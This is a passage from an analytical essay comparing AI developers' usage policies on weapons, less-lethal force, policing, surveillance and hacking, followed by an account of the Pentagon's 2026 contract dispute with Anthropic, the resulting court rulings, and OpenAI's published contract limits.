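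The democratic argument is better. Nobody elected Skydio's executives, and a company with few competitors could stop a government from doing something voters had approved. The restrictions on DJI make this more plausible, because they leave American police with fewer alternatives. But a company that refuses to sell a weapon does not usually overrule the government, which can buy from another company or make its own. Skydio still promises not to sell to repressive regimes, so it accepts that a vendor may refuse some customers. Bry could reply that this is consistent, since those regimes do not answer to voters.

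Elected officials also control American police less directly than Bry's argument about the military suggests. In many places no legislature has decided whether police may arm a drone. The draft New Orleans manual would have left the decision to the police superintendent, so a company that deferred to its customer there would have been deferring to an appointed official.

Most of the companies and critics agree that governments should make the rules. The open letter's signatories asked policymakers to prohibit misuse, and in 2020 Skydio wrote that private industry should not be the "final arbiter". EFF wants legislation because it does not trust companies that make money from police contracts to restrain themselves. They disagree about what a company should do before lawmakers act. Bry would let the customer decide, at least when the customer is the military, while EFF wants cities not to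 buy armed drones.

As a compromise, the pilot design from Axon's ethics board allowed the company to sell the drone only where an elected body had voted for it. Axon would then be enforcing a public decision instead of making its own. If Axon sold the drone as a service, it could also switch off the weapon when police exceeded what lawmakers had approved. For some of the four members who voted for the pilot, this condition was a particularly important reason. It did not persuade the other eight, who doubted that officers would keep to the limits once they had the drone.

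## What AI developers' usage policies say about weapons, defense and security

Skydio's promise was a single sentence about its own drones. AI developers need longer rules because the same model can draft a payroll report, find a flaw in a bank's website and write the code that releases pepper spray from a drone. Customers accept these rules, called usage policies or acceptable use policies, as part of their contract with the developer.

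Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that many developers train their models to refuse requests that would break their usage policies. These refusals do not match the policies exactly. Anthropic warns that a blocked request does not by itself mean that the customer has broken a rule. A customer who does break one can lose access to the model. This threat is weaker for Meta's Llama models, because customers can download them and run them on their own computers. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* acknowledges that the company cannot see what they do with the downloaded models.

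### Killing, injury or the word "weapon"

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not use the term "less-lethal" in their policies. Whether a ban covers a Taser or pepper spray therefore depends on whether it refers to killing, injury or weapons in general.

OpenAI has the simplest rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. The rule applies whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI does not define "weapon", but a Taser is one in ordinary English, and it is hard to argue that pepper spray mounted on a drone to incapacitate people is not.

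Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits assisting "activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". This rule covers the use of a police Taser, which clearly presents a risk of bodily harm. A Taser is not one of the "guns and illegal weapons" that the policy lists among its examples, but the examples do not limit the rule. Meta's newer models, which customers use over the internet, have a separate policy, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms.

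xAI, which makes the Grok models and now publishes its usage policy under the name SpaceXSI, comes closest to a rule based on whether a weapon kills. The only weapons the policy names are biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction (SpaceXSI, 2026). It also forbids "critically harming" human life, without defining the phrase. Pepper spray rarely harms anyone that badly. But these rules appear under the heading "Do not harm people or property", and it would be hard to argue that using a drone to spray someone in the face is harmless.

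Google and Microsoft do not mention weapons in their general rules for AI customers. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that facilitates violence, and it is debatable whether lawful force against an attacker counts as violence. Microsoft's April 2025 code of conduct probably allows some harmful uses under human supervision, although it forbids customers to use its AI services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Taken literally, that ban covers pepper spray, and perhaps also lawful financial harm such as debt collection. But the same list separately forbids actions that may cause physical harm "without appropriate human oversight", which would be pointless if every harmful use were already forbidden. Lawyers usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless.

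A ban on weapons and a ban on harm don't cover all the same uses. The school drones described earlier can ram an attacker without carrying anything that most people would call a weapon. Meta's wording covers ramming because ramming can injure someone. Under OpenAI's wording, the drone's maker could argue that a drone with nothing attached is not a weapon, although OpenAI could answer that anything used to knock someone down is a weapon.

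### Anthropic's rules since November 2026

The most detailed text is Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Anthropic published the current version on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November, according to Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026). The policy has separate clauses on designing weapons, writing software for them and mounting them on drones, and their wording differs in ways that matter for less-lethal devices.

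The design clause prohibits developing, producing, modifying or testing weapons, explosives, dangerous materials and "other systems, including retrofitted hardware, designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". The final phrase, from "designed" onward, could describe only the "other systems" or everything in the list. The clause covers every weapon on the first reading, but on the second a company could use Anthropic's model Claude to design a better pepper-spray canister, since the spray normally delivers neither lethal nor destructive force. The word "other" slightly favours the second reading, because it implies that the earlier items are of the same kind.

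The software clause has no such qualification. Customers may not "develop or operate software or components" for testing or operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". An engineer who used Claude to write a program that keeps a Taser mounted on a drone pointed at a man would break this rule, even if one company had made the Taser and another the drone.

The drone clause forbids customers to "weaponize or integrate weapons onto drones, vehicles, or any unmanned or autonomous platforms", also without mentioning lethal force. Axon proposed to do this with its Taser drone, and Mithril has done it with pepper spray in schools. Anthropic does not define "weapon", so a company like Mithril could claim that its product is safety equipment. It would then have to explain why Anthropic wrote "lethal or destructive" into the design clause but not into the clauses on software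 and drones.

Anthropic requires a human supervisor for dangerous machines that are not weapons. The rule applies when hardware acts on Claude's outputs without human approval and could hurt someone, for example by flying where people may be present, releasing hazardous chemicals or applying electricity to a body. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Any limits on speed, force or dose must be built into the machine or into a controller that works independently of the model.

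The supervision Anthropic requires puts a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Supervision does not make a Taser drone acceptable, because Anthropic notes that its ban on weapons still applies. Machines must also stop when the connection fails, which rules out those designed to keep working after an enemy jams their radio.

### Government customers and their exceptions

Anthropic does not exclude any industry outright, so an arms company or an army may use Claude for its accounts. Meta's Llama 4 policy is stricter. It lists "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything subject to American arms export rules among the prohibited activities that risk death or bodily harm. This may not cover harmless military work, such as translating a menu for a base canteen, but naming the military in general suggests that Meta meant to exclude such work too. However,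 Meta invites government agencies and their partners to contact it about uses the policy prohibits, and it considers their requests case by case.

A one-sentence exception in Anthropic's policy lets the company agree on different rules with some government customers, fitted to each one's "public mission and legal authorities". The contract's restrictions and the safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to mitigate the harms the policy addresses.

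The exception does not list any use that is always off limits, not even fully autonomous weapons. A city police department could ask for an exception, because it is not confined to defense, but a private company such as Mithril could not. Anthropic alone judges whether the safeguards are adequate, so no government can demand an exception, and someone who reads only the policy cannot know what Anthropic has allowed a particular government to do.

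OpenAI prohibits using its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". It may also exempt particular partners from other rules, but each exemption applies only to the approved partner and use, under the approved conditions. Unlike Anthropic's exception, these exemptions are open to private companies.

OpenAI has published more than the others about what it might approve. Its principles for national security partnerships, which its usage policies now incorporate, rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgment. But OpenAI says that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though they need heightened scrutiny. It also says that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People may instead decide in advance what type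 of target a system may engage, where and for how long. A machine that chose its own targets within those limits would be an autonomous weapon under both the Red Cross and the Pentagon definitions. OpenAI's principles therefore do not rule out autonomous weapons, and neither does the Pentagon's directive.

In a stricter passage of the same principles, OpenAI says it does not support systems that "make or automatically trigger decisions" with direct consequences for an identifiable person's safety or liberty. The robot at the gate seems to do this when it picks out one man and shocks him with a Taser, whatever limits its owner has set. OpenAI does not explain which passage would prevail. Neither passage depends on whether a weapon is lethal, so the Taser would be treated no more leniently than a rifle.

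Google may make exceptions for anyone "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". The Pentagon and a maker of school drones would both expect to meet that test. The Microsoft and xAI policies have no general exception for governments. Any company can still negotiate separate terms, as OpenAI did in a Pentagon contract that allows "all lawful purposes" within stated limits.

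### Policing, surveillance and hacking

Anthropic's rules on policing bar customers from using Claude to decide or suggest whom the police should investigate, arrest or charge. Customers also may not use it to track people without consent through their location, biometrics, movements or communications, whether in real time or in stored data. Anthropic gives facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management as examples.

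OpenAI requires approval for all law-enforcement work and forbids real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces and predictions of crime based only on someone's traits or profile. Microsoft prohibits facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. It also prohibits police anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Google prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent but does not mention the police. Meta forbids espionage and restricts the collection of private information without a legal right to it. xAI forbids stalking, espionage, and high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety or rights, but has no rule specifically for police.

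These clauses could restrict armed machines where the weapons rules do not. Google and Microsoft have no weapons clause, so both may accept a pepper-spray drone with a human pilot. If the maker added software that let the drone recognise a man's face and follow him down a corridor, the maker could break both companies' surveillance rules. Under these two policies, it may therefore be harder to justify giving software more control of the drone than to justify arming it.

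The policies' rules on cybersecurity depend mainly on permission and purpose. Anthropic forbids customers to look for or exploit vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner", and it bans malware. It permits security research on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. Its automatic safeguards may still block some of this research, but researchers can apply to a verification program to have the safeguards adjusted. OpenAI prohibits compromising or breaching someone else's system, Google prohibits malware and disruption of others' services, Meta prohibits malicious code, and xAI prohibits hacking. Microsoft bans content that supports "unlawful active attacks", which may allow hacking by a government team if its own country's law permits it.

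Permission is an easier test to apply than lethality. A bank's security staff and a thief search the bank's website for flaws in the same way, but only the staff have the bank's permission.

### The same five cases under each policy

None of the customers in the table below has a special agreement with the developer. In the two drone cases, an engineer uses a model to write the code that flies the drone and works its weapon, and a pilot decides when to fire. In the third case, an army uses a model to build software that jams the radio link between hostile drones and their pilots. In the fourth, an army uses a model to suggest targets for officers to choose from. In the last, a company uses a model to search its own software for security flaws.

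| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama 4) | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School pepper-spray drone | Banned | Banned | Unclear | Banned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Police Taser drone | Banned | Needs approval | Unclear | Banned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jamming hostile drones | Unclear | Needs approval | Unclear | Banned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Target suggestions for an army | Banned | Needs approval | Banned if read literally | Banned | Unclear | Banned if read literally |
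| Finding flaws in one's own software | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

In the four cases that involve weapons or armies, 11 of the 24 answers are unclear. Most of the unclear answers are for Google, Microsoft and xAI, whose general rules were not written for weapons like these.

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would treat a drone armed with a rifle the same way as one armed with pepper spray. Pepper spray may get easier treatment at xAI and Google. A rifle would plainly break xAI's rule against critically harming human life, while pepper spray might not. Under Google's policy, shooting someone would count as violence on any definition, while pepper-spraying them might not. The gateway claim implies that mild weapons will get easier treatment. The policies support this at the companies with vague rules, but not at those with a clear rule on weapons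 or injury.

OpenAI treats the school drone and the police drone differently because the customers are different. Its policy describes how law-enforcement agencies can get approval, including for uses that involve force. A private school-security company would need an individual exemption from the weapons ban.

Jamming is the hardest case for Anthropic. The Pentagon's directive treats some electronic jamming as force that an autonomous weapon can apply, which suggests that a jammer is a weapon, though many people would call it equipment. Anthropic also bans denial-of-service attacks. The term normally means flooding a website with traffic, but it could also describe drowning out a hostile drone's radio signal, which the drone's owner would not authorize. Software that took control of the drone instead would break the rule against unauthorized access to devices. The jammer might save lives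 without hurting anyone, so a customer would have a strong case for an exception.

Read literally, the Google and xAI policies prohibit using their AI to suggest targets, because war is violence and killing an enemy soldier critically harms human life. But both companies sell AI to the Pentagon, so they presumably mean to prohibit only unlawful violence and harm, although neither policy includes that limit.

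All six developers would let a company use an AI tool to examine its own software, but they differ on whether a spy agency could use the same tool on a foreign ministry's network. Anthropic would forbid it because the network's owner has not agreed, and Meta and xAI would forbid it because it is espionage. OpenAI would require the agency to get its approval. Google's and Microsoft's decisions would depend on how they interpret their rules on disruption and unlawful attacks.

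### How the rules on military work loosened

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's ban on activity with a high risk of physical harm listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, an Intercept article republished by Reader Supported News, reported that the military example had been removed. Under the new text, customers still could not "develop or use weapons".

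OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that it had wanted to make the rules clearer and that some national security uses fitted its mission. It was working with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on tools to secure open-source software. This example is reasonable, since the old wording could have prevented work that protects people and harms nobody. But OpenAI could have made an exception for defensive cybersecurity alone. Instead, it deleted the words, which allowed any military work that did not involve weapons or harm.

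Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, already contained the government exception in its current wording. In the policy, Anthropic justifies the exception as a way to balance beneficial uses against potential harms. In its announcement that month, Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis, including early warning of military activity, as an example and said that its bans on designing or using weapons would remain. The exception itself does not include that assurance, so Anthropic could later allow more uses without changing the exception's wording.

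Meta began allowing the use of Llama for American defense work in November 2024. *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* names Lockheed Martin, Amazon's cloud division and Oracle among its partners. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could find faults faster. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models beat Chinese ones. The Conversation's *Meta Now Allows Military Agencies to Access Its AI Software* (2024) described the change as a moral dilemma for Meta's users.

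Meta did this without removing its ban on military use. The ban remains in the Llama 4 policy, published the following spring, which also refers to American laws on biological and chemical weapons that the Llama 3 version of Meta's *Use Policy* does not mention. A student who uses Llama 4 to plan an army's air defenses therefore breaks the license, while Lockheed Martin can do military work with Meta's permission.

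Google later changed the promises about its own conduct that it made in its 2018 AI Principles. It adopted the principles after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. The company pledged not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Even the pledge on weapons did not clearly cover less-lethal ones, because a Taser maker might have argued that its product is meant to incapacitate people without injuring them.

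In February 2025 Google removed both pledges. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security.

Google did not change its rules for customers when it changed the pledge. It had rewritten them two months earlier, and *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presented the rewrite as a simplification with no new policies. The post described the new exceptions as educational, artistic, journalistic or academic, but the policy also has a much broader exception for substantial public benefit, which could cover military work.

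Competition with China is a serious argument for supplying the American military, but it has little bearing on the police. Whether an American city needs a Taser drone doesn't depend on whether China has one. A company that accepted Clegg's or Hassabis's reasoning could still refuse to help put less-lethal weapons on police drones.

### Changes that made the rules stricter

Several later changes tightened the policies. In May 2024, Microsoft banned its Azure OpenAI customers from using real-time facial recognition on police officers' mobile cameras, Quartz reported. A week earlier, Axon had launched an AI product for police. xAI's wording on weapons, which names three kinds, has not changed since January 2025.

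OpenAI has restored some of the control over government work that it gave up in January 2024. The late-2025 version of its *Usage policies* required OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence purposes, and the November 2026 version added law enforcement. This requirement is weaker than the old ban, because OpenAI can approve uses that the ban ruled out. For police departments, however, the requirement is new and stricter than before.

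In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic added a section on hacking, citing its models' growing ability to work as agents and the risk of malware and large-scale attacks. It also rewrote the rules on law enforcement but said the same uses remained allowed and prohibited. The 2024 policy banned every official law-enforcement use except office work and some analysis to find missing people. The current policy bans particular uses and any others that impair people's liberties or human rights. Even if practice stayed the same, the text now allows other police uses by default.

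Anthropic likewise describes most of its November 2026 changes as clarifications of rules it already enforced. As Cornelißen points out, customers and lawyers can now hold a company to the explicit words. The version that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026 already banned developing "weaponization and delivery processes", but it did not mention targeting software or drones. The new text is clearer and probably stricter on both.

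The new text may be looser in one respect. The May version covered systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", and a Taser causes harm even when it works as intended. The design clause now refers to "lethal or destructive force", so the maker of a hand-held Taser has a better argument that it may use Claude to improve the weapon. But the same company would find it harder than before to get Claude's help putting that Taser on a drone.

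## The Pentagon's contract disputes with AI developers

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company agree on different rules with a government, and by January 2026 it had done so with the Pentagon. Military users could use its model Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon wanted both limits removed. When Anthropic refused, the government stopped doing business with the company and tried to make defense contractors do the same.

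This dispute is the best test so far of whether an AI developer can keep its limits under pressure from a state, though it involves only one company and one government. The government could punish the developer as well as stop buying from it, the developer refused in public, and the lawsuits put emails and internal memos on the record.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's two limits on Claude's use were in force throughout, and the Pentagon had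 recorded no security concern about the company.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In a memo on 9 January 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also stated that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a commentary by Rosen from Oxford, reports that the department had 180 days to comply with the order.

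An "all lawful purposes" clause excludes only uses that are already illegal. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own directive, which it can rewrite without Congress. The government can also surveil Americans without a warrant by buying detailed records of their movements and web browsing. The clause would therefore have allowed much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from defense contracts, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

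The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

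### Whether a supplier may refuse lawful uses

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and that a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has a veto over it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that commanders are left unsure what they can rely on when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

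Michael gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

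The phone call is the better example, because a commander facing a swarm of drones cannot wait for a company to answer. The second example is much weaker, because Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only that Anthropic could decline to supply Claude for two purposes, and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Lin also wrote that the department was free to choose its vendors. Both sides therefore accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and in court they disputed what else the government could do to a supplier that refused.

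Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggested, since the more an army depends on a supplier it cannot control, the more risk it faces. That risk is a reason to find a second supplier, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes boots for the Army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts.

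### How far Anthropic's refusal went

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the oversight they would need did not exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic did not oppose autonomy in weapons as such. Amodei described partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, as "vital to the defense of democracy", and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical.

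So this limit might not be permanent. If a later model passed convincing tests, Anthropic would lose its first reason for refusing, although it could still object that nobody was overseeing the weapons properly. The limit on surveillance is firmer, because Amodei considers mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values no matter how well the software works. A more accurate model would arguably make such surveillance more dangerous.

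The line between partly and fully autonomous weapons is also unclear in some cases. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. If a drone picks its own targets while an operator watches, the Pentagon counts it as an autonomous weapon. Anthropic could argue that it is or is not fully autonomous, because a person is still involved but does not choose the target.

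### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Law enacted in 2010 | Law enacted in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
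| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description. The government first warned that the company could shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

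Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons the risk had grown. She found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand and that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott it. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

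In Washington, the judges first declined to suspend the other designation while they heard the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. In September, two of the three judges upheld the designation. They read the 2018 law as covering anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version to refuse certain work. The majority wrote that the Pentagon could not avoid this by keeping an old version, because it cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

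This argument is stronger than the one about a remote off switch, since armies do need updates. Government lawyers had also told Lin that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to check as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). But every developer shapes its models through training, so the same reasoning could apply to any AI supplier that disagrees with the Pentagon. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in dissent. Based on the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", she took "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

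The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, because the 2018 law is broader and the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. But they conflict on motive, since Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, while the majority found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it explains much less well why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, including those whose work had nothing to do with weapons.

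Neither case is over. The government appealed the March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court to wait for the decision from Washington. Axios expected an appeal against the August ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but it is unclear whether the government has filed one. Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

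Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported a rehearing (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). By mid-November, the full court had not decided whether to grant one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

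### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the same day the government cut off Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced three red lines and published some of the contract's wording. OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI developer the same terms.

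The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits that are narrower than the red lines.

| Stated red line | Published contract language |
|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | No "independently" directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules |
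| No mass domestic surveillance | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |

If the Army fitted a rifle to the robot at the gate and let software choose whom to shoot, OpenAI's red line would forbid its model from directing the robot. The contract would forbid this only if another rule required human control. The Pentagon's directive lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons, so the contract's ban might not apply if they approved this one. The word "independently" could narrow the ban further, since the Army might argue that a robot with a supervisor does not act independently.

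OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its rules. The published text supports this only partly. Its sentence about testing cites the directive by date, January 2023, but its sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Even a contract tied to today's policy would still leave room for autonomous weapons, because that policy already allows them.

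OpenAI's better reply is that it has protections beyond the agreement's wording. Its models run only in the cloud, in data centres rather than on the weapons themselves. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement does not allow. The company also runs its own safeguards, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and its security-cleared staff help oversee the work.

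That is an obstacle for a drone at the front, where an enemy can jam its radio link, but much less of one for the robot at the gate, which could be connected to a data centre by cable. The classifiers might detect a request to pick a human target, but they may not be able to detect whether an officer approves each shot. OpenAI has since added principles to its usage policies that let people approve a type of target in advance, so its safeguards may no longer be meant to stop every autonomous weapon.

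Anthropic had the stricter wording but could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. OpenAI has a way of checking, so it is better able to notice a breach. An internal memo attributed to Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but no public evidence shows how well they work.

The amendment of 2 March strengthened the surveillance terms. It bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, which was Amodei's main example. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may still allow surveillance that picks up Americans by accident. Rosen points out that neither company's limits protect foreigners from mass surveillance. OpenAI announced no matching change to the weapons clause and does not seem to have published any later amendment.

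The September ruling also makes OpenAI's safeguards less secure. If a classifier blocked an operation that the Pentagon considered lawful, the government could argue that OpenAI had manipulated its product so as to deny its function. OpenAI could answer that the Pentagon had agreed to the safeguards, but under the majority's reading, good intentions would not help the company.

### What Google, xAI and other suppliers accepted

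In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Google and xAI do not appear to have published their terms, so outsiders cannot check whether either company negotiated safeguards like OpenAI's. Both have probably accepted some form of the "all lawful purposes" clause, since Hegseth's January memo requires it in every AI contract and he told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns.

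As of September, the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Lin's orders did not prevent this, because they let the Pentagon change suppliers lawfully. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, Anthropic's new model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, had begun using it.

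### Which limits held

Anthropic never gave up its two limits, but they did not keep AI out of the uses the company objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to developers with looser terms.

The limits depended mainly on Anthropic's decision not to give the Pentagon everything it wanted. The usage policy did little to protect them, since its government exception would have allowed the company to agree.

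Anthropic's contract did more to restrain the military than Skydio's public promise about its drones. Both limits were already in the contract, so the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them, and the company could refuse. Skydio had made only a promise, so soldiers could attach grenades to its drones without asking anyone. But nobody outside the government can say whether the military always obeyed Anthropic's contract. The limit was "purely contractual", in Lin's words, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

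Technical controls can stop a use without anyone's cooperation, which makes them unpopular with customers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to get the model to answer them. That was sensible for disease research, but it shows that a developer can relax a technical control for a customer as easily as it can rewrite a contract. OpenAI's controls over military use may be stronger, though no known dispute has tested them.

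The court orders did more to protect Anthropic than to protect its two limits. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic feared that the designation and the boycott would cost it billions in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The March injunction removed much of that threat and lifted the order that had led civilian agencies to drop Claude. Without the injunction, refusing the Pentagon would have cost far more, and other developers would have had a stronger reason to give in. But no judge ordered the Pentagon to respect the two limits, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

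Anthropic refused a month before any court helped it, knowing what Hegseth had threatened. Its refusal is some evidence that companies will keep such promises even when doing so could lose them sales. That evidence is limited because Anthropic had many other customers and had already given up most of its restrictions on military use. A small company that sold mainly to the Pentagon might not have survived long enough to win in court.

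Rosen argues that private contracts cannot replace public rules, and the dispute supports this. Hegseth was right that nobody elected Anthropic, but voters had no direct say in the OpenAI agreement either. The Pentagon and OpenAI negotiated it quickly and in private, without oversight from Congress. A law on autonomous weapons would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, and would answer the objection that a company was overruling an elected government.

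### Less-lethal force in the contracts

None of the published terms mentions less-lethal force, Tasers or riot control agents, but their wording still affects these weapons. Anthropic's contract barred "lethal autonomous warfare". If the robot at the gate of an Army base carried a Taser and chose its own targets, it might have fallen outside that ban, because a Taser seldom kills and guarding a base in peacetime is not warfare. Amodei's public statement refers to "fully autonomous weapons", which would include the robot. Anthropic's standard usage policy would also forbid it, but the Pentagon had its own, looser version.

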